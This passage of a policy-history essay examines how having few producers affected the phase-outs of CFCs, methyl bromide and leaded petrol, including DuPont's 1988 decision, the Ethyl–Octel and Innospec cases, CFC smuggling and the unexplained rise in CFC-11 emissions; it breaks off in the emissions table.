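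DuPont could take this risk because CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. They brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. At Hoechst, the largest German maker, CFCs' share of revenue was about 0.5 per cent.

DuPont moved in 1986 partly because it expected governments to act. Thin margins don't explain the timing, since margins had been thin for years and DuPont had earlier responded by ending its search for substitutes. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry did something decisive. EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A treaty was likely to set milder limits than American law might, and it would also bind ICI and Atochem, which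 American makers had good reason to want after the aerosol ban.

DuPont said that the science decided the matter. Heckert claimed that the company acted as soon as it saw hard evidence, and another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates give this some support, since the economics of CFCs can hardly have changed between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the Ozone Trends Panel's report came out in between. McFarland had been the only industry scientist on the panel, so DuPont was well placed to judge the findings.

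But DuPont already had strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide in the ozone hole there in 1987, yet on 4 March 1988 DuPont was still telling senators that deep cuts were unnecessary. There were also early signs of ozone loss over the rest of the globe, but according to Hoffman and Wells's *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, neither the treaty's negotiators nor the American rule-makers took them into account.

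Falkner points out that the panel's report prescribed no policy. DuPont could have defended the Montreal compromise, as most CFC users did. Its pledge of the 1970s had also let DuPont decide when research was credible enough. The evidence had been weak for much of the time since then, but the pledge set no deadline.

Falkner himself puts more weight on who controlled the technology. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so their idea of a feasible deadline came largely from the companies. In *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (March 1987), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked how negotiators should match the treaty's limits to an "orderly and technologically feasible phase-in of substitutes" at home.

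After the treaty, company announcements kept changing what looked feasible. The industry's leading replacement for CFC-12 was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial quantities before 1993, but a year later DuPont promised them by the end of 1990. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and set a 1995 target in April 1989. Germany then pressed its European partners for an early date. In the 1990 treaty talks the Europeans argued for ending CFC use by 1997, while the United States, whose largest maker doubted that date could be met, held out for 2000.

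The makers did not control every use of CFCs. Electronics firms had expected to wait for a replacement for CFC-113, but AT&T and others developed new cleaning fluids, or soldering methods that left nothing to clean, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol firms chose hydrocarbons such as butane over the makers' HCFC-22. By 1996 about 90 per cent of the German market for household refrigerators had switched to hydrocarbons, which hurt Hoechst's plans for HFCs. By 2017 only about 15 per cent of the uses that had relied on ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues.

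The makers had the most influence in large cooling systems, where they had close ties to the equipment firms. Elsewhere they profited less from substitutes than one might expect from Maxwell and Briscoe's argument, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its CFC business when electronics firms gave up CFC-113.

The evidence suggests that DuPont changed its position in 1986 mainly because it feared tougher American law and wanted its European rivals bound by the same rules. The panel's report then determined the timing of the 1988 announcement. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why DuPont's executives urged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the timetable, since they would have had little reason to do so without a new product to sell.

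### What the small number of makers added

There were so few CFC makers that one could change the whole industry's position. DuPont's 1986 statement ended the makers' joint opposition to international controls. Steed then tried to win over the others through the makers' trade association. The European makers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and at first would accept a cap only if it allowed some growth. CFC users, from repair shops to electronics multinationals, were too varied to coordinate in this way.

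Having few makers could also delay an agreement, because some of them had a government's support. ICI was Britain's largest industrial firm, and Gareau gives this as one likely reason why the British government resisted controls for so long.

CFC makers also cared whether their competitors would face the same limits. DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that its terms would not give European makers an advantage. After Hoechst set itself an early phase-out date, it asked the German government to seek the same date across Europe. Such assurances are easier to give when the rivals are few and well known.

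DuPont supplied only about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so it could not have ended the trade by itself. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* quoted a critic of a complete phase-out who suspected that other companies would fill the gap if DuPont and others stopped. Limiting every maker's output made this much less likely, at least among countries that had joined the treaty.

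The clearest practical benefit of having few makers was joint testing. Before anyone could sell a new refrigerant on a large scale, someone had to show that it would not poison people or damage the environment. DuPont had given toxicity testing as one reason substitutes would take about five years. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC makers from around the world set up two joint programmes, one to test toxicity and one to test environmental effects. Membership later grew to seventeen. The companies avoided paying for duplicate tests, and regulators in different countries could rely on the same results. DuPont and ICI could share this work because toxicity results gave neither company an edge, and they kept competing to build the first plants.

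CFCs made up a small part of the cost of most products that used them, which reduced opposition from users. If a refrigerator contains a kilogram of CFCs and the price rises from $1.50 to $15 a kilogram, the refrigerator costs $13.50 more to build, and few buyers will notice. This had little to do with the number of companies making CFCs.

Owners of old equipment had more to lose. DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in 1994, but in 1993 American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars would need them for their air conditioning. The American government, worried about a backlash from drivers, asked DuPont to continue for another year. Having a single large supplier to ask also made the ban easier to delay.

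Small makers gained little from the switch to substitutes. By 1989 the three smallest American producers had been sold, which probably explains why the EPA's list of CFC makers was shorter in 1992 than in 1988. The treaty did not require companies to license the new technology, though developing countries had pressed for access to it. The large makers planned to specialise in different substitutes, which would limit competition among them. Concentration therefore let the leading companies gain from the ban at the expense of their smaller competitors.

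### Were the substitutes ready before the treaty?

If the makers already had substitutes, the Protocol only approved a change that would have happened anyway, and we can learn little from its success about harder cases. Gareau comes close to this view. He argues that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only when profitable alternatives were fairly clearly on the way, and he calls the Protocol a best-case scenario for CFC makers. Maxwell and Briscoe also say the switch was feasible because the makers had identified several alternatives by the early 1980s.

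Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) calls the claim that CFC alternatives were ready beforehand "almost entirely wrong" and argues that the threat of deep cuts drove companies to develop them. This reading helps the article's case for using the Montreal Protocol as a model for ending fossil fuels, but there is also quantitative evidence for it.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. The published version (Dugoua, 2025) again concludes that the treaty increased research on alternatives.

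The comparison group accounts for a general rise in chemical research. It is less able to separate the treaty's effect from those of other events that affected only ozone-related chemicals, such as the discovery of the Antarctic hole or the Ozone Trends Panel's report six months after the signing. Patents and articles also measure only research, and companies may patent many chemicals they never sell. Still, increases this large would be unlikely if the work had already been done.

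Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a ready substitute. In its 1986 statement, DuPont said that it had known of suitable compounds since 1980 and that one of them, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production. It also said that nobody had an incentive to redesign equipment for CFC-22 or bring the others to market. DuPont estimated that, with the right incentives, it would take about five years to test the compounds, build the plants and adapt the equipment. In 1988 company officials still told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away.

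The makers knew which molecules to try, but the toxicity results, the factories and much of the equipment did not yet exist. The solutions that electronics firms adopted were even less ready, since in 1987 the industry still regarded CFC-113 as essential. DuPont knew of substitutes in 1980, dropped them when regulation looked unlikely, and went back to them in 1986 when regulation looked likely again. Its spending on them rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Knowing the candidates made the treaty easier to accept, but companies did not spend heavily on them until they faced the prospect of limits.

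### Methyl bromide, where the makers had nothing else to sell

Methyl bromide also had few makers, but that was not enough to make them accept a ban. Farmers pump this gas into soil to kill pests before planting, and exporters use it to fumigate goods. It destroys ozone, and the Protocol's members agreed to control it in 1992. Gareau names five companies that took part in the early technical discussions: Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. The list of CFC makers was about as short, and Atochem was on both.

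Gareau cites an estimate that each 10 per cent cut in methyl bromide emissions could, under certain conditions, do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and half of the US amount was used on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

The makers of methyl bromide, by contrast, resisted a ban, because they had no plans to sell an alternative and could only lose from one. They sat on the treaty's expert committee for the chemical, and according to Gareau, manufacturers and many users there fought for the committee to conclude that no alternatives existed. France and Israel, both home to large makers, opposed international limits. The treaty's members still agreed in 1997 that developed countries would end ordinary use by 2005, and in 1998 the committee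 reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses.

Exemptions were far easier to get for methyl bromide than for CFCs. An exempt use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas for methyl bromide a government had only to find that doing without it would cause "a significant market disruption", a test that strawberry and tomato growers could meet more easily. In 2003 the United States warned that refusing its request could break up the domestic coalition behind the treaty, and the other members reluctantly allowed American growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, when use was supposed to end. In 2007 the American exemption was still more than 5,000 tonnes, against 700 for the European Union. By 2009 the United States accounted for over 90 per cent of all such exemptions.

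The limits still had an effect. The 2007 exemption came to roughly a fifth of what the United States had used in 1991, although that comparison leaves out quarantine and shipping uses, which the treaty did not restrict. The small number of makers did not prevent a large cut, but it also did not lead any of them to press for a faster one, as DuPont had.

The makers' lack of a substitute may not be the whole explanation, because the users were different too. A refrigerator manufacturer could pass on a small extra cost, and its competitors faced the same one. Strawberry growers feared losing sales to Europe and to China, which had ten more years to comply and used very little methyl bromide. Gareau doubts that the chemical affected their competitive position much, and one study he cites found that the final cost to growers would be a fraction of the cost assumed in the American request. But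 the growers were organised and had the support of the US Department of Agriculture.

A ban can succeed without a good chemical replacement, as it did for halons, the gases used to fight fires. Testing equipment and training firefighters accounted for about 90 per cent of halon emissions, and users could stop using halons for both. Large existing stocks could cover real fires, so Montreal Protocol members ended production in developed countries in 1994, two years before CFCs. Strawberry growers could not cut their use as easily, because they needed new fumigant for each planting.

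## Did having few tetraethyllead makers speed or slow the end of leaded petrol?

The United States had four makers of TEL in 1974, and by 2010 the whole world apparently had one. Unlike with CFCs, no government capped TEL production in those years. Regulators instead limited the lead in petrol, and the companies that stayed in the business made good money from a shrinking market. The last remaining maker bribed officials in Indonesia to keep the market there open.

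### The makers

Ethyl Corporation was the only American supplier of TEL from the 1920s until 1948, when DuPont began selling it too. PPG followed in 1961 and Nalco in 1964. Sales were growing with the number of cars, and neither the technology nor the cost of a plant kept newcomers out. Competition also held prices down. Between 1960 and 1974 the price of TEL rose 17 per cent while prices in general rose 57 per cent.

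By 1974 DuPont had 38.4 per cent of the American TEL market, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8. That gives an HHI of about 3,000, not far below the figure of about 3,500 for American CFC production in 1986. DuPont was the largest maker of both products. Judging by market concentration alone, the EPA could have allocated TEL quotas as easily as it later allocated CFC quotas.

Then the market began to collapse. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, and almost all new American cars from 1975 had one and needed unleaded petrol. The EPA also limited the lead in the remaining petrol. American use of TEL and a related lead additive fell by about 60 per cent, from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, so companies had little reason to build new plants. PPG lost money on lead additives in 1979 and had given them up by 1983.

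The two largest makers did much better. From 1974 to 1979, DuPont and Ethyl each earned returns well over one and a half times the chemical industry's average. TEL was the cheapest way to stop engine knock and a tiny part of the cost of petrol, so refiners bought about as much of it after a price rise as before. A price cut would have lowered the makers' profits without increasing total sales.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, thought the makers' pricing practices helped to keep prices up. The FTC (1979) put DuPont's 1977 sales of lead additives at over $200 million. It objected, for example, to the makers giving customers long notice of price rises, because this also alerted competitors. An appeals court threw out the FTC's order in 1984, finding that the makers had not colluded and that the two smaller ones had competed hard. Nalco, for instance,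 gave discounts on more than 80 per cent of its sales.

### Why American rules went through the refineries

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of their petrol in steps. Ethyl and others sued and won before the first panel of judges (ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1976, a law reporter's summary), but the full court then upheld the rules.

Only four companies made TEL, but a cap on their production would have suited the EPA's purposes badly. Cars with catalytic converters needed petrol with practically no lead, and under a cap refiners could have spread the remaining TEL thinly over all their petrol and still ruined the converters. A cap on American plants would also have missed the lead in imported petrol, whereas a limit on lead in petrol applied to importers as well as refiners.

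Refiners were also few enough to regulate one by one, unlike the thousands of firms that used CFCs. The United States had roughly 300 refineries in the early 1980s, and several of the companies that bought TEL were among the largest in the world.

From late 1982 the EPA allowed 1.1 grams of lead in each gallon of leaded petrol. It cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, a reduction of 91 per cent in a little over three years. Each refinery had to meet the limit as an average over a quarter, and until the end of 1987 refineries could trade. Suppose the limit is 0.5 grams:

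| | Leaded petrol made | Lead per gallon | Lead used | Lead allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery A | 100 million gallons | 0.3 g | 30 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Refinery B | 50 million gallons | 0.9 g | 45 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Both | 150 million gallons | 0.5 g | 75 tonnes | 75 tonnes |

For example, refinery A has modern equipment and needs little lead, so it sells its spare 20 tonnes of lead rights to refinery B, which is 20 tonnes over its limit. B gains time to modernise, and the average across the two stays at the limit. In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused rights for later quarters, which rewarded those that cut early.

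These rules required nothing of the makers. They gave the valuable rights to refiners, whereas the CFC quotas gave them to producers. DuPont, Ethyl and Nalco lost customers and got nothing in return. By the early 1980s forecasters expected American use of lead additives to fall to about 90 million pounds in 1990, less than a tenth of the 1974 figure. US law banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

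### Ethyl stops production

The leading foreign maker was a British company founded in 1938 as Associated Ethyl, later renamed Associated Octel and, in 2006, Innospec. BP, Mobil and Texaco had once been partners in it. In 1998 their refineries still received a share of the profit on the TEL they bought, so three of the world's large refiners had a small financial stake in TEL's survival.

In 1993 Octel made about 60 per cent of the world's sales of lead additives, worth more than $540 million, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Ltd* (1998). It had plants in England, France and Italy. Ethyl had about 30 per cent, from a single plant at Sarnia in Canada, which left at most about a tenth for all other companies.

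Between October 1993 and March 1994, Ethyl and Octel agreed that Ethyl would stop making TEL and resell Octel's instead. Octel would supply up to 35,000 tonnes a year at a discount until 1998, and after that a fixed share of whatever capacity Octel chose to keep. Ethyl took over Octel's bulk shipping. Ethyl closed the Sarnia plant in March 1994.

The FTC argued that the deal would raise prices. Ethyl could not get more than its quota, so it could no longer win customers by undercutting Octel. The companies had also tied the price Ethyl paid Octel to the price Octel charged refineries. If the two moved together dollar for dollar, Octel could raise its refinery price by $100 a tonne and collect another $3.5 million from Ethyl on 35,000 tonnes. Ethyl's costs would rise by the same amount, so it would have little reason to hold its own price down.

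In the settlement, Octel agreed to supply as much as Ethyl wanted for American customers, at a price no longer tied to Octel's own. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* (1998) explains that removing the limit on supply should encourage Ethyl to compete harder on price. The agency decided it was not practicable to make Ethyl reopen its Sarnia plant.

The FTC was doing its job of protecting buyers. But the deal had closed one of the world's few TEL plants and limited what the second-largest seller could sell, and someone trying to end leaded petrol would have wanted both. The FTC's order did little practical harm, because by then Americans used TEL only in fuel for piston-engine aircraft and racing cars, and the order did not lift the limit on what Ethyl could resell abroad.

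A year later Octel agreed to buy Oboadler, one of the other two remaining makers, for about $100 million. In *The Associated Octel Company Limited; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1999), the FTC said it expected no new makers because a plant took time and money to build, environmental rules applied to it, and demand was falling. A newcomer would also have to pay to clean up the site once sales ended. That cost probably discouraged existing makers from closing too, since they could postpone it by continuing to produce.

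The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Octel supply Oboadler's American distributor with unlimited TEL for fifteen years. Octel could end this after ten years, but only if it had left the TEL business everywhere. In both settlements, the American government required a TEL maker to supply as much as its distributors asked for.

| Year | Market | Shares | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
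| Before 1948 | United States | Ethyl alone | 10,000 |
| 1974 | United States | DuPont 38%, Ethyl 34%, PPG 16%, Nalco 12% | 3,000 |
| 1993 | World | Octel 60%, Ethyl 30%, others 10% | 4,500–4,600 |
| 1998 | World | Octel 80%, two others 20% | 6,600–6,800 |
| 2010 | World | Innospec alone | 10,000 |

New makers entered while sales were growing. As sales fell, makers left or sold out to Octel, so the industry became most concentrated after most rich countries had stopped using tetraethyllead.

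### Octel's income from a declining product

CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue when it promised to give them up. TEL made up about 79 per cent of Octel's sales in 1998, according to Octel Corp.'s *Form 10-K* (1999), its annual report to American investors. Great Lakes, a chemical group that also made methyl bromide, owned Octel until May 1998, when it spun the company off to shareholders. Octel ended 1998 with about $300 million of long-term debt.

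World sales of TEL had been falling by about 12 per cent a year since 1990, and managers expected them to fall by about 15 per cent a year from then on. They planned to "maximize the cash flow through the decline". They had closed the French and Italian plants in 1996 and one of three TEL units in Britain in December 1998. They were halving the British workforce and looking for "further industry consolidation", which soon came with the purchase of Oboadler.

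A slightly slower decline was worth a great deal to such a company. Suppose TEL earns $100 million this year and profits then fall by a constant fraction *d* each year. Ignoring interest, total profit from now on is

*100 + 100(1 − d) + 100(1 − d)² + … = 100 / d*

in millions of dollars. With a 15 per cent annual decline the total is $667 million. With 12 per cent it is $833 million, a quarter more, although the first year's profit is the same. Every large customer that put off its switch pushed Octel towards the higher total.

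Octel told investors, correctly, that refineries would be slow to change because the new equipment was expensive, and that some would rather run without it until they closed. Octel could therefore often profit from delay without doing anything. It was also developing other fuel additives, but these made up only about 14 per cent of its sales in 1998.

The small number of makers also made delay more valuable to each of them. Suppose keeping one country on leaded petrol for a few more years would earn the industry $20 million in profit and cost $5 million in lobbying or bribes. One of five equal makers would gain only $4 million from paying the whole cost itself, so it would do better to leave the job to another maker. A single maker would gain the full $20 million. Companies can share lobbying costs through a trade association, as CFC makers did in the 1970s, but sharing the cost of bribes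 is harder because bribery is a crime.

### Bribes in Indonesia and Iraq

Indonesia planned to stop using leaded petrol in 2000 but missed the date. In *Corrupt Executives Sent To Prison For Pumping Toxic Leaded Fuel Overseas*, Peeples quotes a November 2006 email in which an Innospec executive reported that the company had supplied Indonesia with 28,390 tons of TEL since the start of 2000, earning $277 million in revenue. Lead makes up about 64 per cent of TEL's weight, so this amount contained up to about 18,000 tons of lead.

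In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington to bribery and fraud, and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London over Indonesia. The fullest account of the payments is the complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), filed on the same day. Innospec settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations. But it did acknowledge in its criminal plea that it had paid Indonesian officials about $2.9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*. (The FCPA is the American law against bribing foreign officials.)

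In one scheme, Innospec agreed to pay an official $40 for each tonne of TEL ordered above 4,000 tonnes a year and $50 for each tonne above 5,000. He earned more than $250,000 in both 2000 and 2001. The $50 was about half a per cent of the average price in the 2006 email, roughly $9,800 a ton. The company recorded one of the payments as legal fees. In another scheme, $700,000 went to a Swiss bank account in exchange for all the TEL business of Pertamina, the state oil company, from 2000 to 2003.

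Some of these bribes probably won orders from rival suppliers without prolonging the use of leaded petrol. There is more specific evidence of deliberate delay. In May 2004 an employee of Innospec's Indonesian agent wrote that the agent was trying to stop officials from switching to unleaded fuel in January 2005, and might need more money for "Lead Defense activities", one of several names staff used for the bribery, according to the SEC. In January 2005 the agent won a further order of 446 tonnes in exchange for a $300,000 payment meant for a Pertamina official. Innospec made $1.9 million on that order.

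Indonesia switched to unleaded petrol five or six years late, in 2005 according to the SEC or 2006 according to Andrew Goymer, the judge who sentenced four of the company's former staff in London. Goymer said the delay was a direct consequence of the company's actions and called the corruption "endemic, ingrained and institutional", according to his remarks printed in Vitou and Kovalevsky's *Supersize me* (2014). He thought the company wanted to profit from the sales and gain time to develop an alternative.

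The defendants argued that Indonesia had economic reasons to keep using lead. Goymer accepted that no country can switch overnight but thought the company had used this as an excuse. He had heard three months of evidence, so his view deserves weight. But the jury had to decide only whether the defendants had conspired to bribe officials, not how many of the five or six years the bribes accounted for. According to the 2006 email, Indonesia missed its date "for a number of reasons". At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the bribes lengthened the delay, probably by a year or more, since the agent was working against a specific date.

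The size of the bribes is uncertain too. The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* reported corrupt payments of more than $8.5 million in Indonesia, about three times the American figure. Goymer said nobody could quantify how much of the money that went to agents was corrupt, because some of it paid for legitimate work.

Innospec paid kickbacks to win contracts in Iraq. Between 2000 and 2003 Iraq bought TEL through the UN's Oil for Food programme, which let the country sell oil despite sanctions and spend the proceeds on humanitarian supplies. Innospec's Swiss subsidiary added about 10 per cent to its prices to cover payments to the Iraqi government. So money under UN control was paying for TEL in 2002, when the UN's environment programme, UNEP, began its campaign against leaded petrol.

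After the programme ended, Innospec paid Iraqi oil officials for further orders. In 2006 it also paid $155,000, according to the SEC, to spoil a field test of MMT, a rival octane booster. Its agent boasted that the test had failed "against all odds", but he was asking for another $50,000 at the time and had reason to exaggerate his part in it. It is also unclear whether a successful test would have ended Iraq's use of lead, though Innospec was worried enough to pay to prevent one.

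The SEC counted $6.3 million of illicit payments in the two countries and $60 million of profit on the contracts. Prosecutors thought the penalties could exceed $400 million in America and $150 million in Britain, according to FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010). Innospec could not pay nearly that much, and the authorities did not want to put it out of business, so it paid $40.2 million in all, including $2.2 million for breaking the American embargo on Cuba. Lord Justice Thomas, who sentenced the British subsidiary, called its $12.7 million share "wholly inadequate". The company's own investigation cost at least another $32 million, so the affair probably wiped out the profit on the contracts in the SEC's case.

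Dennis Kerrison, chief executive until 2005, received a four-year sentence, and his successor, Paul Jennings, received two years. A sales scientist received 18 months, and a business director received a suspended sentence. The settlement did not stop Innospec from selling TEL, and four years later the company was still selling it for cars in Algeria.

### How the last countries stopped

UNEP campaigned through the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which it helped to found in 2002. The Partnership brought together governments, oil and car companies and campaign groups, but it had no power to make anyone act. Its members gave technical help, told the public about the harm from lead, and pressed governments to set phase-out dates and invest in refineries. African governments had already agreed at a meeting in Dakar in 2001 to aim to end leaded petrol by the end of 2005, and almost all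 of sub-Saharan Africa met that date.

Refineries were the obvious place to focus because they had to replace the octane that TEL provided. They could blend in ethanol or a similar compound, or rearrange the petrol's molecules by reforming, which takes expensive equipment. A country that imported its petrol could order a different grade, but one with an old state refinery had to find the money to modernise it. Octel noted in its 1998 report that the World Bank was also urging countries to drop TEL.

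The remaining market was small by 2014, when UNEP listed six countries where cars could still legally use leaded petrol: Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen. Innospec told Peeples that it sold TEL for cars only to Algeria, which planned to stop in 2015 but did not do so until July 2021.

If Innospec's account is right, the other five countries had either stopped in practice or were getting lead from old stocks, imported petrol or another maker. Peeples mentions unconfirmed rumours of producers in China and elsewhere. The official statements that Innospec was the only maker rest at least partly on what companies had told the authorities, so they don't rule out a small plant that sold only within its own country. No Chinese exports have been confirmed, and any that occurred were too small to keep many countries on leaded petrol.

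### Leaded aviation fuel

About 98 per cent of TEL went into fuel for cars in 1998. Most of the TEL used today goes into 100LL ("low lead"), a fuel for piston-engine aircraft. Many of these engines need more octane than ordinary unleaded petrol provides, and aviation authorities have to approve any replacement fuel.

The *Background document for tetraethyllead*, from Britain's chemicals regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that a single British company is understood to be the world's only maker of TEL. The company makes the TEL and blends it into an additive at one site, then exports all of the additive to fuel blenders. HSE prepared the document while considering whether companies should need specific permission to use TEL in Britain. That permission would cover uses of TEL, including blending, but not its manufacture.

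The European Union went further in 2022, when it added TEL to its list of chemicals that need permission. The requirement took effect in May 2025, so fuel blenders in the EU have had to apply to keep using TEL. The British factory can still sell it elsewhere.

In October 2023 the US EPA formally found that lead from aircraft engines endangers public health, which obliges it to regulate the emissions. But in 2024 Congress told airports that had been selling leaded 100LL fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until a suitable unleaded fuel was available there. Legislators were worried that pilots might put in a fuel their engines could not use.

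### Could Britain have cut off the supply?

By the end of 1998 Octel made all its TEL at Ellesmere Port, near Liverpool, and supplied about 80 per cent of world demand. Britain could have set a date for ending these exports. It never did, although it banned leaded petrol at home in 2000, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. Octel had more than 1,100 British employees, and its buyers were foreign governments and refineries that could stop buying at any time.

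Governments came closest to controlling exports through the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in dangerous chemicals. In 2004 its members added TEL to the list of chemicals that exporters may ship only as the importing country allows. This helped governments that wanted to keep TEL out, but it could not help a country such as Indonesia, where officials were taking money to keep it coming in.

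An export ban might have failed if other companies had started making TEL. It is not hard to make by the standards of the chemical industry, as PPG and Nalco showed in the 1960s. Refiners would also have paid a great deal for it. At $9,800 a ton, the TEL in a litre of petrol with half a gram of lead costs less than one cent, so tripling the price would have added less than two cents per litre. That price would have tempted a chemical company in a country without a ban.

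But a newcomer would have needed years of sales to recover the cost of a plant, and the market was shrinking. The only real test of whether a cut in supply would attract newcomers is the closure of Ethyl's Canadian plant in 1994, which removed about 30 per cent of the world's supply. Five years later the FTC still counted only three makers. The test is weak, though, because Octel had stepped in to supply Ethyl's customers, so there was no shortage to attract anyone. By the time Innospec had no known competitors, the case for a ban was stronger, because few countries still used leaded petrol and a rival would have had almost nobody to sell to.

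An export ban would not have modernised any refineries, so countries that relied on TEL would have needed several years' notice and, in many cases, help paying for new equipment, which is much of what the Partnership worked on. A fixed date would mainly have helped with the holdouts. A company about to lose the right to export would have had no reason to pay an Indonesian official for more time, and Algeria would have had a reason to finish its refinery work before 2021.

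## What happened when CFCs were made or sold outside the controls?

The few companies that made most of the world's CFCs in 1986 soon lost that position. As plants in rich countries closed, China raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group whose investigators pose as buyers of banned goods. The Montreal Protocol allowed this because its developing-country members could make CFCs until 2010. Russia was also still making them in 1995. The European Union ended ordinary production that year and the United States followed in 1996, but millions of people in both places still owned cars and refrigerators that ran on CFCs.

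### Smuggling in the 1990s

The bans opened a wide gap in CFC prices between countries. In the late 1990s a trader could buy CFC-12 in China for about $2 a kilogram and sell it in the EU for $35.

American authorities estimated that smugglers brought between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the country in 1994 and 1995, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of what American plants made in 1986 alone. Industry analysts put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Both estimates are rough because nobody could count the gas that got through.

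Most smuggled CFCs came from plants in Russia and China that made them openly. Traders then lied about what the gas was or where it was going. Brokers declared Russian CFCs as cargo in transit to Latin America or the Caribbean, where the chemicals were still legal, and sold them in the United States. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way. Other traders passed off new gas as recycled gas, which the treaty let them trade without restriction. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, although Russia had no scheme to encourage anyone to recover old gas.

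A German company, Taifun, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. The shipping papers listed a legal refrigerant, but Taifun told its customers the gas came from old German military stocks. A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and tested the contents, which were too pure to be recycled. Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000. At the prices EIA gives, the markup on the CFCs alone could have reached $21 million.

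Some smuggled CFCs came from Europe, where some of the original producers were based and plants could still make limited amounts for developing member countries. Between early 1999 and mid-2000, traders smuggled about 880 tonnes into India through Nepal, mostly from European plants. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent, while Nepal taxed them at 5 per cent. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes in that period but used only about 50 tonnes a year, a discrepancy that anyone comparing the figures could have noticed.

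The American government set up a joint taskforce of police, customs and environmental officials in 1995. From 1998 to mid-2003 it secured convictions or guilty pleas from 119 defendants, who received a total of 76 years in prison. It seized 900 tonnes of CFCs, a small part of the estimated illegal trade. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country must license its CFC imports and exports. EIA credits American prosecutions and new European bans on selling and using CFCs with shrinking the black market by the end of the 1990s.

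### Paying China to close its plants

Border controls did not stop production of the cheap gas. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which rich members finance to cover poorer members' costs of complying, addressed this by paying China to close its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010.

The payment gave Chinese plants a reason to stop early. DuPont had expected to earn money from substitutes, but a Chinese owner who closed three years before the deadline would lose three years of legal sales. At $2 a kilogram, China's 1996 output was worth about $88 million. Whoever paid the plants to close early had to replace only their lost profit, which was part of that amount.

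The Fund could buy out only the plants that the Chinese government knew about, and after those closed, people still knew how to make CFCs and customers still wanted them. In 2005, while the closures were under way, EIA's investigators went back to a refrigerant exporter in Ningbo that had twice offered them illegal gas in the 1990s. The exporter had a new name and an official export licence, but it had used up its quota. Its sales manager offered to ship CFC-12 anyway, in packaging for the legal refrigerant R134a.

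### A rise in CFC-11 that nobody had reported

From 2006 governments reported almost no production of CFC-11, and by 2010 the treaty had banned the production of all CFCs for uses that release the gas. Remaining CFC-11 emissions should have come from the bank, mostly old insulating foam, and should have fallen every year as less gas remained in the foam.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as before 2012. Their evidence came from air samples that the American agency NOAA collects at remote sites around the world.

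Scientists can work out emissions from such samples because ultraviolet light destroys a fairly steady fraction of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the average molecule lasts 57.5 years, about 1/57.5 of the total disappears annually. The total falls by less than that when new gas replaces some of the loss, so

*emissions = amount in the air ÷ 57.5 − yearly fall in the amount*

One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. The table gives a rough version of the calculation, which treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. Weights are in thousands of tonnes.

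| | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Weight of CFC-11 in the air | 5,900 | 5,500 |
| Destroyed each year | 103 | 96 |
| Measured yearly fall | 50 (2.1 ppt) | 24 (1.0 ppt) |
| Implied emissions | 53 | 72 |
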